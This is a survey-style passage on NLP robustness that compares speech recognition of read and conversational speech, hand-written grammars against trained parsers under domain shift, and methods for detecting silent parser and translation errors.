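Lippmann reports that the first word error rates on Switchboard were near 67%, with a recognizer that was state of the art on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, reports that the best system in an April 1995 evaluation had an error rate of 43% when it adapted to each speaker and 50% when it did not.

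Human transcribers got about 4% of the words wrong, judging by a check of more than 14,000 words. The transcribers were court reporters and temporary workers. The checkers were linguists and speech scientists, who listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the waveform and voted on difficult passages. The true error rate may be slightly higher, because people checking an existing transcript may accept some doubtful words, but that could hardly account for a tenfold difference.

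Switchboard differs from read news sentences in more than speaking style, since the telephone removes part of the signal and the wording of conversation is harder to predict. To isolate the effect of speaking style, researchers needed recordings in which the words and the speakers stayed the same.

### Airline queries, spoken and then read

Butzberger and colleagues had recordings of 241 ATIS requests, each made spontaneously and later read from a transcript by the same speaker. The recognizer's training speech was almost entirely read. The researchers switched off its grammar, so it treated all 1,025 words as equally likely at every point and the language model could not correct acoustic errors.

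| Test speech | Sentences | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 241 | 33% |
| Spontaneous, all | 241 | 43% |
| Spontaneous, fluent | 144 | 32% |
| Spontaneous, disfluent | 97 | 56% |

They concluded that disfluencies caused the whole difference, because fluent spontaneous speech was as easy to recognize as read speech. But the 33% WER for read speech covers all 241 sentences, while the 32% for fluent spontaneous speech covers only 144. If the other 97 were harder to recognize even when read, the read versions of the fluent 144 would have had a WER below 33%, and speaking them spontaneously could have raised it.

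A second experiment varied the training speech instead. The test set was 447 other spontaneous requests, and the recognizer now used the same bigram grammar, with a perplexity of 20, in every run. TIMIT in the table is another corpus of read sentences. Each training set also included 800 recordings of breaths. The last column comes from a later check by Butzberger and colleagues.

| Training speech | Utterances | WER | Average detail of the models used |
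|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 5,000 | 26.9% | 4.56 |
| TIMIT and Resource Management | 8,990 | 20.5% | 5.06 |
| Read ATIS | 8,732 | 15.2% | 5.96 |
| All the read speech | 16,922 | 14.6% | 6.14 |
| Spontaneous ATIS | 7,545 | 10.2% | 6.03 |
| Read and spontaneous ATIS | 15,477 | 9.6% | 6.26 |
| Everything | 23,667 | 9.6% | 6.31 |

Training the recognizer on the 7,545 spontaneous utterances gave far better results than training it on more than twice as many read ones. Once it had been trained on all the ATIS speech, adding about 8,000 read sentences from other sources did not improve the results.

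The spontaneous training set might have given better results only because it contained more of the sound combinations that occur in the test. Butzberger and colleagues checked this by looking at which phone models their recognizer used. It built a specialized model of a phone, for example for one pair of neighbouring phones or one word, only if the training speech contained enough examples. Otherwise it used a more general model. The researchers numbered the kinds of model from 1, for a phone regardless of context, to 7, for a phone in a specific word, and averaged these numbers over all the test speech.

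The system trained on read speech made over 40% more errors than the one trained on spontaneous speech, and poor coverage cannot explain the gap. Poor coverage would have led the read-speech system to use more general models, but its models were slightly more specific on average (6.14 against 6.03). Coverage did matter among the read sets, where the WER fell as this average rose. A difference in how people pronounced the sounds is the more likely cause of the gap between read and spontaneous training.

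However, some of the benefit of training on spontaneous speech in this check could have come from rooms and microphones more like those in the test. SRI, where Butzberger and colleagues worked, had recorded much of the read ATIS speech, while the test requests came from several sites with different recording conditions.

The errors suggest that pronunciation was a cause. The system trained on read speech often confused "for" with "four" and "to" with "two", while the system trained on spontaneous speech almost never did. These pairs sound alike in careful reading, but in casual speech "for" becomes "fer" and "to" becomes "tuh". A recognizer trained on casual speech can learn these forms and use them to tell the words apart.

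### The same words in three styles

In 1995 Mitch Weintraub and colleagues at SRI made a similar comparison with conversations between people. Pairs of speakers held Switchboard-like conversations and later read transcripts of what they had said. They also acted the transcripts out, trying to sound spontaneous. All three versions went through a telephone channel. Ostendorf and colleagues give the WERs:

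| Style | WER |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 52.6% |
| Acted | 37.4% |
| Read | 28.8% |

The difference comes from the manner of speaking, which accounts for 23.8 points, or 45% of the errors in conversation. Unusual vocabulary and ungrammatical sentences cannot explain it, because the word sequences were identical. A word missing from the recognizer's vocabulary was missing in all three versions, and the language model gave the correct transcript the same probability each time. Accent and anatomy cannot explain it either, because the speakers were the same, and the telephone affected every version.

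The other 28.8 points of WER remained even when people read aloud. Recognizers of the mid-1990s had WERs below 10% on news sentences read in quiet conditions, so the wording of conversation and the telephone line must have caused many of these errors. Lippmann calls speaking style one of the primary reasons for the high error rates on Switchboard, and these figures suggest that it was not the only one.

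The effect also appears in Japanese. In *Pronunciation variant analysis using speaking style parallel corpus*, Nakajima, Hirano and colleagues (2001) recorded conversations and read-aloud versions with the same words. Both words and individual phones were harder to recognize in the spontaneous speech.

Ellis (2005), in *Transforming Spontaneous to Read Speech*, looked for the acoustic difference between the two styles in SRI's paired recordings. He aligned the two versions of each utterance and compared the frequencies of the peaks in a smoothed spectrum, which correspond roughly to the resonances of the vocal tract. When he plotted the spontaneous frequencies against the read ones, the slope was below 1, so the resonances moved less in conversation than in reading, as one would expect if the tongue and lips stop short of their usual positions. Differences between speakers were much larger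 than differences between styles, but a recognizer trained on recordings of many people reading aloud has training data from a wide range of speakers and very little casual articulation.

### Disfluency or articulation

The two SRI studies seem to disagree. In the first, fluent spontaneous requests were no harder to recognize than read speech, and disfluencies caused the entire loss in accuracy. In the second, every version used the same words, yet the WER rose by 83% from reading to conversation, compared with 30% for the airline requests.

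The disagreement is partly about definitions. Butzberger and colleagues counted a sentence as disfluent if its transcript marked any of seven features, several of which are features of articulation. Drawn-out words affected 36 sentences and unusual stress 22. Fillers affected 24 and long pauses 17, while self-corrections affected only 7, word fragments 5 and mispronunciations 2. Fillers led to an error 92% of the time, unsurprisingly, since the recognizer had no model for them, but drawn-out words also did 81% of the time.

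The same researchers had also listened to 148 difficult ATIS sentences to find the causes of the errors. They attributed 30% of the errors to poor or poorly modelled articulation, 20% to fillers and breaths, and 20% to missing words and a weak language model, and could not clearly explain the rest. These judgements were subjective, but they suggest that disfluency in the narrow sense of "um" and false starts was only part of the problem even on ATIS.

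Someone asking a computer for a flight also has good reason to pronounce every word, and Butzberger and colleagues note that ATIS users often over-articulated after the system had misunderstood them. Two people on the telephone share a topic and can ask each other to repeat something, so they can mumble and still be understood. If speakers reduce words that their listener can guess, fluent sentences should contain far more reduction in conversation than in requests to a machine, and both results would be correct for the kind of speech they were based on.

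The acted recordings partly support this account. Speakers who followed a transcript did not have to plan what to say, so they probably hesitated less than in real conversation, but imitating a casual manner still raised the WER by 8.6 points over reading. The remaining 15.2 points could come from genuine hesitation, from stronger reduction than people produce on purpose, or from both. Comparing fluent conversational utterances with read versions of the same utterances would separate these effects, but neither Ostendorf and colleagues nor Lippmann reports this comparison.

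### What reduced the errors before neural networks

Lippmann credits the fall in error rate from about 67% to roughly 40% to more training data and to better adaptation and modelling. Switchboard grew from about 2 hours of speech in its early versions to 240. In the ATIS experiments, matched speech helped more than a larger quantity of read speech, which suggests why the extra Switchboard data helped so much. Matched text had likewise helped language models more than a larger quantity of mismatched text.

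Speaker adaptation lowered the error rate by 7 points in the 1995 evaluation. Vocal tract length normalization lowered it by about 2 more in Janus, a recognizer from Carnegie Mellon University.

Pronunciation modelling, which seemed the natural remedy for reduced words, had mixed results. In Janus, adding casual pronunciations to the dictionary had lowered the WER by 0.6 points, and weighting each variant by its likelihood had lowered it by another 0.8. Ostendorf and colleagues then added some of these pronunciations, for the 100 most frequent words, to a different recognizer. Its WER rose from 47.0% to 47.5% without weights and to 47.1% with them. They suspected that the variants suited only the acoustic models that Janus's builders had developed them for.

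Their own idea, meant to limit the confusions that extra variants cause, was to allow casual pronunciations only where the speaker seemed to be speaking casually. They assumed that each word has a hidden speaking mode m, such as careful or sloppy, and calculated the probability of a pronunciation q of a word w as

P(q | w, cues) = Σₘ P(q | w, m) × P(m | cues)

The cues to how carefully someone is speaking include the speaking rate, the loudness and the neighbouring words. Suppose a speaker drops the first syllable of "because" 70% of the time in sloppy speech and 10% of the time in careful speech. If the cues make sloppy speech 80% likely, the dropped form has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If they make sloppy speech 10% likely, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the dropped form competes much less with similar-sounding words.

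A classifier that used only acoustic cues to predict where the acoustic model would go wrong was mistaken 25% of the time, compared with 36% by chance. Speaking rate and the presence of silence were the most useful cues. But the method lowered WER only from 54.8% to 53.7%, according to ISIP's summary of the 1996 workshop where the group worked. Another group lowered WER from 46.4% to 45.3% by learning alternative pronunciations from data. In *Effective Acoustic Modeling for Rate-of-Speech Variation in Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech Recognition*, separate models for fast and slow speech removed 2% of the errors on Switchboard.

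In the autumn of 1997, the best of six systems still had a word error rate of 35.1% on a second collection of Switchboard calls. Researchers could describe how conversation differed from read speech, as they could with noise, but they had no equation to predict which sounds a speaker would drop.

### Human parity and natural conversation

In 2016 a Microsoft team using neural networks reported a WER of 5.8% on a standard set of Switchboard calls, far below the earlier 43%. Professional transcribers scored 5.9%, and the team described its result as human parity. The 0.1-point difference is too small to show that the machine was better.

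The main objection is that Switchboard is not representative of conversation. Its speakers talked about assigned topics, and developers had hundreds of hours of similar calls for training. In 1997, the system with a WER of 35.1% on Switchboard got 54.4% on CallHome, which consists mostly of calls to relatives and friends. Parity on Switchboard therefore doesn't establish parity on less formal conversation.

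*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice-software company Hume AI, tested about 40 recognizers on 15.4 hours of natural English conversation between two people. The best had a WER of 6.45%, the median was 9.64% and the worst was 31.54%. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports 1.91% on clean audiobook recordings, though with a different model. The recognizers also ranked differently on the conversations, and a good score on clean read speech was a poor predictor of performance on them. Hume keeps the recordings private, which prevents developers from training on them but also makes the results hard to check.

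*CASPER* (2025) reports a much worse WER, 31%, for Whisper large-v3 on 1.95 hours of spontaneous dialogue, although the same model had matched or beaten listeners in noise. It attributes the errors to disfluencies, informal phrasing and dependence on earlier context, which it considers rare in the model's training data. Because the sample is small and comes from one source, the result is weak evidence about conversation in general.

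The way researchers now score transcripts hides one of the old problems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes filler words from both the recognizer's output and the correct transcript before counting errors, so a system isn't penalized for leaving out every "um". Hume uses the same scoring program. Removing fillers is reasonable if users want a readable transcript, but the scores don't measure how well a system transcribes everything a speaker said.

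How much harder conversation is than read speech depends on the system. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) compared read and spontaneous speech in African languages and found that the change in WER depended on both the language and the model. The paper warns that a good score may reflect the recordings a model was trained on rather than an ability to generalize.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), also from Hume AI, reports direct evidence of such dependence in 11 open recognizers, mainly using speeches from the European Parliament. Some of the official transcripts are wrong. For example, a speaker says "Thank you Mr. President" and the transcript has only "Mr. President". The highest-scoring models often reproduced these mistakes, which lowered their measured WER. Models often did this less on generic synthetic voices and on new speakers from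 the same parliament, and they could transcribe some of the disputed words correctly when given only a short stretch of the recording.

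## Hand-written grammars and rules compared with trained systems

The trained systems described so far lost accuracy on unfamiliar text, but training may not have been the cause, since a system built from hand-written rules might have lost just as much on the same text. In name finding, the hand-coded Proteus lost only slightly less than the trained MENE when the topic changed. Hand-written rules helped much more in the 2006 translation task, where Systran roughly kept its quality on editorials while the statistical systems got worse.

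Hand-written and trained parsers can be compared more closely, because researchers tested both on the same sentences with the same scoring method.

### A Dutch grammar and two trained parsers

*Grammar-driven versus Data-driven* (Plank and van Noord, 2010) compared three parsers for Dutch. Plank and van Noord expected Alpino, which has a hand-written grammar, to cope better with new domains than MST and Malt, which learn everything from annotated sentences. Van Noord was one of Alpino's developers.

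Alpino has more than 800 grammar rules and a large hand-written dictionary. It grew out of a grammar for a spoken dialogue system, and its developers spent ten years extending it, partly by parsing large collections of text and studying the results. The rules usually allow many analyses of a sentence, so Alpino also needs a trained maximum entropy model to choose among them. For 536 newspaper sentences, Alpino produced 45,011 analyses. Choosing among them at random would have given an F-score of 76.6 for the links between words, and always choosing the best would have given 95.7. The trained model scored 89.4, gaining 13 of the possible 19 points over random choice.

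All three parsers trained on the same 7,136 sentences from six Dutch newspapers. Plank and van Noord then tested them on 95 Wikipedia articles in ten domains and on 186 texts from the Dutch Parallel Corpus in 13 domains, which ranged from medicine to political speeches. They used the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words that a parser links to the right head with the right label, leaving out punctuation. To measure sensitivity to domain, they averaged the changes from the newspaper score:

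average change = Σᵢ wᵢ × (LASᵢ − LAS₀)

where LASᵢ is the score on domain i, LAS₀ is the score on held-out newspaper text, and wᵢ is the domain's share of all the words in the test corpus. Suppose a parser scores 80 on newspapers, 82 on a domain of 9,000 words and 70 on a domain of 1,000 words. The average change is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = +0.8, even though the parser lost ten points on the smaller domain. Gains can hide losses in this measure, but it does take the newspaper score into account, which a standard deviation across the new domains would not.

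| Parser | Newspaper score | Average change, Wikipedia | Average change, Dutch Parallel Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.76 | +0.81 | +0.22 |
| MST | 83.63 | −2.2 | −0.27 |
| Malt | 79.95 | +0.59 | +0.4 |

Across all 23 domains, Alpino, which uses a hand-written grammar, was significantly less sensitive to domain shift than the trained parser MST. Malt, a trained parser with no hand-written rules, was also significantly less sensitive than MST and did not differ significantly from Alpino. Plank and van Noord left the reason for the difference between Malt and MST to future work.

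Although Malt was stable, it was the least accurate of the three in every domain, and its average on Wikipedia was still about 11 points below Alpino's. Alpino's lead over MST grew from 7 points on newspapers to about 10 on Wikipedia.

The gains over the newspaper score suggest that some of the new text was easier. Nobody trained a parser on Wikipedia for comparison, so the size of each change could reflect domain shift, the difficulty of the text, or both. The differences between the parsers are more informative because all three parsed the same sentences. On the Dutch Parallel Corpus, every average change was below half a point, so that corpus was a weak test of brittleness.

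The grammar's advantage was clearest with unfamiliar words. In *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, Plank and van Noord correlated accuracy on Wikipedia articles with the share of words missing from the newspaper text. The correlation was −0.39 for MST and −0.28 for Malt, but only −0.07 for Alpino, which has special procedures for numbers, compounds and names that its dictionary lacks. They excluded three lists of cycling winners from these correlations. MST had its lowest scores on those lists, but Alpino and Malt did very well on them.

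Plank and van Noord also retrained all three parsers without any features based on words. Without them, the average change on Wikipedia was −11 for MST, −4.9 for Malt and −0.63 for Alpino. This fits the idea that the trained parsers relied more on what they had learned about individual words, but the test was uneven because Alpino kept its dictionary.

The experiment may also have favored Alpino in one way and the trained parsers in another. The correct analyses for the new domains were Alpino's own output after human correction. This avoided the conflicting annotation rules that had spoiled the 2007 parsing competition, but where two analyses were defensible, the correctors may well have kept Alpino's. MST and Malt, the trained parsers, received part-of-speech tags from Alpino. In a separate test, replacing an ordinary tagger's tags with Alpino's raised MST's score from 78.7 to 82.1 and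 Malt's from 75.3 to 80.6. The tags may have passed on some of Alpino's ability to handle unfamiliar words, making the trained parsers look less brittle than they were.

Alpino had also learned from more text than its rivals. Its developers had trained its tagger and some of its preferences on large amounts of its own output, much as McClosky and colleagues had done with an English parser. Its robustness could come from the rules, from this extra text or from both.

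### The trained part of an English grammar

An English comparison gave a similar result. In *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies*, Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues tested a parser using the hand-written English Resource Grammar against two trained parsers. All the trained components learned from the same WSJ sentences. On new WSJ sentences, the grammar-based parser scored 92.9 and the trained parsers 86.8 and 86.7. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that the grammar also helped on other kinds of text, including an essay about software, transcribed dialogues and Wikipedia articles. But their WSJ data left out the roughly 15% of sentences for which the grammar had produced no acceptable analysis, so the WSJ scores don't cover the sentences where it was weakest.

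Like Alpino, the English Resource Grammar needs a trained model to rank the analyses its rules allow. *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars* (MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues, 2010) measured how much accuracy this model loses in a new domain. There was reason to hope for a small loss, because hand-written rules often capture more general facts about a language than one treebank contains, and McClosky and colleagues had found that their reranker, a similar model, transferred well from WSJ to the Brown corpus.

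MacKinlay and colleagues used English brochures about hiking in Norway and Wikipedia articles about computational linguistics, with about 92,000 words of training text from each. They counted how often the top-ranked analysis was correct in every detail, and calculated an F-score over smaller pieces of meaning, such as Kim being the one who leaves in "He persuaded Kim to leave".

| Training text for the ranking model | Hiking: fully correct | Hiking: F-score | Wikipedia: fully correct | Wikipedia: F-score |
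|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 13.7% | 77.4 | 13.3% | 77.7 |
| The other domain | 36.7% | 84.9 | 33.6% | 82.5 |
| The other domain and about 11,500 words of the target | 45.0% | 88.1 | 37.9% | 84.1 |
| The other domain and about 23,000 words of the target | 46.5% | 88.9 | 40.3% | 85.4 |
| The same, with the target text repeated | 47.7% | 89.1 | 42.0% | 86.3 |
| The target domain only, about 92,000 words | 52.5% | 90.8 | 44.1% | 87.9 |

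Training on the wrong domain lowered the F-score by 5 to 6 points and the share of fully correct analyses by 10 to 16 points. Because the grammar stayed the same, the loss came entirely from the trained ranking. MacKinlay and colleagues describe the loss as in line with what other researchers had found with other parsers, so the hand-written rules had not made the ranking any less dependent on its training text.

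The rules did limit the damage from a bad choice. Choosing at random still gave an F-score above 77, presumably because every candidate obeyed the grammar and shared many details with the correct analysis. An earlier trained model had already narrowed the candidates to at most 500, so the choice was not fully random. The test also included only sentences for which an annotator had found a correct analysis among the grammar's candidates, so it could not reveal weaknesses in the rules themselves.

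The hand-written dictionary also covered the hiking brochures better than the Wikipedia articles. The grammar's developers had expanded it considerably for the project that produced the hiking text. It lacked 9% of the distinct words in the brochures and 43% of those in the articles, or 2.5% and 7% if every occurrence of a word is counted. Technical articles contain more rare words anyway, but the developers' choice of text had also shaped the dictionary, much as a training corpus shapes a model.

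When the target was hiking text, adding about 11,500 words of it to the Wikipedia training data closed roughly half of the gap between mismatched and matched training. In the other direction, adding the same amount of Wikipedia text closed 30% to 40% of the gap. Repeating the added text two to ten times usually helped a little more, because it kept the larger corpus from outweighing the smaller one.

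The effect was much larger on dialogues in which two people, one playing a robot, searched for coloured blocks. With a ranking model trained on hiking brochures, 45.6% of the analyses were fully correct. Adding only 4,500 words of the dialogues to the training data raised this to 74.0% and increased the F-score from 75.9 to 89.0. But the training and test dialogues came from the same small collection, so the gain might be smaller on conversations about other topics.

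### The cost of moving to a new domain

MacKinlay and colleagues estimated that annotating 750 sentences, about 11,000 words, would take less than 20 hours. The work is quick because annotators accept or reject individual constructions until only one of the grammar's analyses remains, instead of drawing trees. The annotations correct only the ranking of analyses, so if the grammar lacks a construction, someone still has to write a rule for it.

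Writing rules for a new domain by hand could take far longer than producing them with a program. In 1992, a government-sponsored competition required systems to extract facts about terrorist attacks, such as the names of victims and perpetrators, from news articles. The University of Massachusetts entered a system that relied on 389 patterns, which two graduate students with long experience of the system had written by hand in roughly 1,500 hours. *Automatically Constructing a Dictionary for Information Extraction Tasks* (Riloff, 1993) describes AutoSlog, a program that produced a replacement set of patterns with 5 hours of human work.

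AutoSlog learns from articles paired with the facts that a system should extract from them. If the facts for an article list a diplomat as the victim, AutoSlog finds the first sentence that mentions the diplomat. If that sentence contains "the diplomat was kidnapped", that clause matches one of 13 general templates, a subject followed by a passive verb. AutoSlog then proposes a pattern that labels the subject of "was kidnapped" as a victim in any article.

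Some of the patterns AutoSlog proposed were bad. From a sentence beginning "they took 2-year-old gilberto molasco", it produced a pattern that labeled anything someone "took" as a kidnapping victim. A person therefore had to review the 1,237 proposed patterns, and the 5 hours included that review. On two sets of 100 new articles, the patterns kept after review achieved 96.3% and 99.7% of the performance of the hand-written ones.

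The comparison of 5 hours with 1,500 hours overstates AutoSlog's advantage because it leaves out the work of preparing correct answers for 1,500 training articles. The competition supplied those answers, but a developer in a new domain would have to prepare them. Riloff's *Automatically Generating Extraction Patterns from Untagged Text* later presented a version that removed most of this work, since it needed only articles sorted into relevant and irrelevant. It performed about as well on the same task.

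By 2010, trained systems had most of the best results in name recognition. In *Domain Adaptation of Rule-Based Annotators for Named-Entity Recognition Tasks*, Chiticariu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2010) tested whether rules could still compete. They wrote a general-purpose recognizer with about 400 rules, in a language designed to keep such rules short, and then customized it for three text collections. The table gives F-scores on test data.

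| Collection | Original rules | Customized rules | Rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (CoNLL-2003) | 64.2 | 91.8 | 590 |
| Enron e-mails | 76.5 | 85.3 | 33 |
| Broadcasts and newswire (ACE 2005) | 57.3 | 89.0 | 261 |

The customized rules did better than the best published results from trained systems, which dated from 2003 and 2005. They scored 88.7 against 84.7 for organizations in the Reuters articles, for example, and 84.5 against 77.9 for people in the e-mails.

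The low scores of the original rules exaggerate their brittleness. Over half of the organizations in the Reuters collection were sports teams, which the original recognizer was not designed to find. The annotators also labelled "New York" as an organization when it meant a team, while the recognizer always labelled it as a place. The developers fixed this with five rules that treat city, county and state names in sports articles as teams unless a word such as "in" comes before them. Both problems came from differences in labelling conventions, and a trained recognizer would have had the same trouble with them.

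Other losses were real failures to recognize names. The developers added 431 rules and word lists in response to examples in the Reuters articles, and these alone raised the F-score for people by 22 points. One of the additions recognized names in lists of players.

The customized rules also fitted the texts the developers had worked from better than the test texts. They scored 96.6 on the Reuters training articles and 91.8 on the test articles. On the e-mails, they scored 91.9 in training and 85.3 in testing. Harder test material may explain part of these gaps. But the developers had studied labelled examples and changed the rules until the scores improved. A training program does much the same, and the two methods carry a similar risk of fitting one dataset too well.

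Customizing the rules for all three collections took eight person-weeks. Chiticariu and colleagues considered that reasonable for rule-based work, citing another team that spent six weeks customizing a recognizer for the ACE data and then six months tuning it. They conceded that the process might still be too slow for wide use. The developers also relied on the same kind of labelled text that a trained recognizer needs, but a person could trace the resulting system's errors to particular rules.

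Rules could fix a domain shift failure with much less work when the missing knowledge fit into a short list, as it did with Tateisi and Tsujii's biomedical terms, though annotated abstracts improved their tagger even more.

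## Whether a system's failures could be noticed

Accuracy scores do not show whether users could notice a parser's errors. When a parser finds no analysis for a sentence, the gap is visible, and someone can check the sentence by hand. A complete but wrong tree is a silent error, meaning that the output carries no sign that it may be wrong. Zhang and Wang note that parsing is one of the first steps in many applications, so later steps inherit and amplify its mistakes. They also warn that a parser is not robust just because it can return a tree for almost any input. On their 97 samples of the Brown corpus, the Bikel parser's F-score ranged from the high 70s to almost 90.

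### One sentence in three parsers

A verb's frame is the pattern of objects and other phrases it can take. If a grammar's dictionary lists "walk" only as a verb without an object, it lacks the frame used in "The guide walked the visitors to the gate".

A strict grammar returns no analysis for a sentence that begins "the guide walked the visitors" if it can analyse "the guide walked" but has no rule that allows "the visitors" to come next.

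A grammar with a fallback still returns output when a sentence, such as "the guide walked the visitors to the gate", doesn't fit the dictionary entry for its verb. One kind of fallback outputs the largest pieces the grammar can analyse, here "the guide walked", "the visitors" and "to the gate", without connecting them. A program that only needs noun phrases can use these pieces, and the missing connections show that something went wrong. Another kind lets any verb take any frame. The grammar then finds the right analysis, in which the guide takes the visitors to the gate, but it also finds one in which "the visitors to the gate" is a single phrase, like "visitors to the museum", and has to choose between them. Unless the developers mark analyses that used the fallback, the output doesn't show that the dictionary entry failed to fit.

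A parser trained on a treebank has no list of permitted verb frames, so it can parse "walked the visitors to the gate" even if "walked" never has an object in its training text. It backs off to the behaviour of verbs in general, many of which take objects, and returns a complete tree. But if "visitors to" is common there, the parser may wrongly attach "to the gate" to "the visitors", producing a tree that looks as complete as the correct one.

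### How often strict grammars returned nothing

Missing frames were a serious problem for large grammars. Carroll and Briscoe, in *Apportioning Development Effort in a Probabilistic LR Parsing System Through Evaluation*, describe an English grammar with around 800 rules and a dictionary of about 64,000 entries for 40,000 words. Briscoe estimated in 1994 that the grammar found at least one analysis for only about 20% of sentences in a general corpus such as Brown. The largest source of error on new text was missing frames, mostly for verbs.

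*Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of the grammar on 20,000 random sentences and fragments from the corpus's written texts. The grammar had been built for conversations about appointments and e-mails about online shopping. At the time, it failed on any input with a word missing from its dictionary, apart from names and numbers. Only 32% of the inputs contained no such word. The grammar found an analysis for 57% of those, and 83% of the analysed inputs had a correct analysis among the candidates.

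Out of every 100 inputs, about 82 got no output and 18 got at least one analysis. For 15 of those 18, the candidates included a correct analysis, but a ranking model would still have had to pick it out. Inputs of 10 to 20 words had an average of 64 candidates. For the other 3, every candidate was wrong, so rule systems could make silent errors too, in this case for about one in six of the inputs they analysed.

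On new text from the domains it was built for, the grammar typically analysed over 80% of inputs, and at least 90% of those received a correct analysis. Moving to the British National Corpus therefore increased silent errors somewhat and visible failures far more. A developer could notice the change by counting the inputs that received no analysis, without annotating any sentences.

Baldwin and colleagues then looked for why the grammar failed on inputs whose words were all in the dictionary. They guessed what had blocked the analysis, rephrased the input slightly to avoid that obstacle, and checked whether the grammar could now analyse the input correctly. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because of rounding.

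| Cause of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known word with a missing entry | 32% | "table" listed as a noun but not as a verb |
| Missing multiword expression | 8% | "off screen" |
| Missing or overly strict rule | 39% | "He's a hell of a nice guy" |
| Error in preparing the text | 4% | "Whilst" tagged as a name |
| Unusual fragment | 4% | "Small world" |
| Parser ran out of space | 4% | long sentences with many possible attachments |
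| Ungrammatical text, or only names and numbers | 11% | postal addresses |

Missing verb frames were less important here than in Carroll and Briscoe's system. Of the words with incomplete entries, 56% were nouns that the dictionary listed only as verbs or adjectives, and 15% had the right part of speech but lacked a frame. One likely reason is that this dictionary was much smaller, with about 10,500 entries, so it often lacked more basic information about a word.

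Baldwin and colleagues recommended adding words before rules, because new words usually fit existing types and could also help with the 68% of inputs that the grammar had rejected for unknown words. They estimated that supplying every missing rule would raise coverage of the full sample by only 12 percentage points. Even that seems too high, because 43% of the 32% of inputs with known words failed, and missing rules affected 39% of those failures, or about 5% of the full sample.

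Roughly one failure in nine involved text that was not a grammatical sentence or phrase, so returning an empty output was reasonable. But most failures involved ordinary English, so a user who took an empty output to mean that the sentence was strange would usually have been wrong.

### What relaxed constraints gained and lost

Carroll and Briscoe responded to the 20% estimate with a grammar of about 400 rules that worked on part-of-speech labels and did not check verb frames. It covered 79.0% of Susanne, a part of the Brown corpus that they used for development. Coverage was 68.7% on transcripts of British radio programmes, which they had not used in this way.

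To measure the effect of the missing check, they took 250 sentences that the new grammar could analyse and put the dictionary's verb frames back. The grammar then failed on 31 of them, or 12%. These failures were false alarms, because the sentences were acceptable but the dictionary, although large for its time, still had many omissions.

Relaxing the constraint let in wrong analyses that frames would have ruled out. Without frames, a Susanne sentence of average length, about 20 words, could be expected to have 238 analyses, and more than a tenth of the sentences in the corpus had over 100,000. Carroll and Briscoe trained a probabilistic model to choose among the analyses and tested it on 250 other sentences that the grammar could analyse correctly.

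The evaluation measured how often the chosen analysis had no phrase that partly overlapped a phrase in the hand-checked tree. A partial overlap means the two analyses group the words in incompatible ways. The model's choice avoided overlaps in 59.6% of sentences, compared with 40.4% for a random choice. The correct analysis avoided them in only 80.1%, because the grammar and the treebank followed different conventions. The 20-point gap between the model and the correct analysis is therefore a better measure of the model's mistakes than the 40% of sentences with an overlap. The output did not mark any of these mistakes.

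Many of the grammar's remaining failures were fragments of dialogue, which it rejected because it required a complete sentence. Carroll and Briscoe kept that requirement because dropping it would have increased ambiguity. They also called coverage a weak measure, because the grammar could find an analysis for a sentence without finding the right one.

Making a system degrade more gradually therefore tended to make its failures harder to notice. Outputting pieces preserved the warning as long as the next program checked for gaps. Relaxed rules removed the gaps, turning some empty outputs into correct analyses and others into silent errors. The grammar without frames still gave some warning, because it returned nothing for 21% of sentences in its development corpus and 31% in the unfamiliar one.

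### Why the highest score could not serve as a warning

Because of smoothing, a statistical tagger can label a sentence full of unknown words, and a treebank parser can almost always build a tree. This avoids empty outputs, but it also means that users can't detect a problem by counting the sentences the system fails to analyze, as they can with a strict grammar.

The program's own score is a poor substitute. Suppose a parser considers two trees for a sentence, gives them probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴², and picks the first. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the first tree 99%, but this only means that it scored much higher than the second, and both may be wrong. The undivided probability is no easier to use, because it gets smaller with every additional word, so a long newspaper sentence with a correct tree can score far below a short tweet with a wrong one.

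When a speaker says a word that is missing from a speech recognizer's vocabulary, the recognizer outputs the closest word it has, even if the match is poor. Phrase-based translation systems copied unknown words unchanged into the output, which accidentally warned readers of a problem, but there was no such warning when a familiar word was used in a new sense.

### Confidence scores in speech and translation

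Researchers tried to recover a warning by estimating the probability that each output word was right. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, based their estimates on word posterior probabilities. The simplest version looks at the system's list of candidate translations, adds up the probabilities of those that have a given word in a given position, and divides by the total for the whole list:

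p(e in position i | f) = Σ p(f, candidates with e in position i) / Σ p(f, all candidates)

Here f is the original sentence and e is the word. Suppose a system has three candidates for the German "Wir können das machen". "We can do that" has a probability of 0.004, "We can make that" has 0.003 and "We could do that" has 0.001, for a total of 0.008. The two candidates with "do" as the third word have a combined probability of 0.005, so the posterior of "do" is 0.005/0.008, or about 0.63. "We" is the first word in all three, so its posterior is 1.

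A program can then mark every word that scores below a chosen threshold as a possible error. Developers set the threshold on separate text, using translations whose errors they know. Requiring an exact position is too strict, since an extra word early in one candidate shifts every word after it. Ueffing and Ney also tried counting nearby positions, aligning the candidates with each other, and ignoring position.

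The posterior is calculated from the system's own candidates, so it can detect where they differ but not an error they all share. Shared errors are most likely in a new domain. In the medical heading that a parliamentary system mistranslated, the right word for "mode" was "method", but the system had never seen that translation. If every candidate contains "fashion" instead, "fashion" gets a posterior of 1. Ueffing and Ney also calculated confidence from separate word and phrase tables, a method that works on the output of any system, including a rule-based one. This method doesn't depend on the system's own candidates, though tables built from the same parallel text would lack the same translations.

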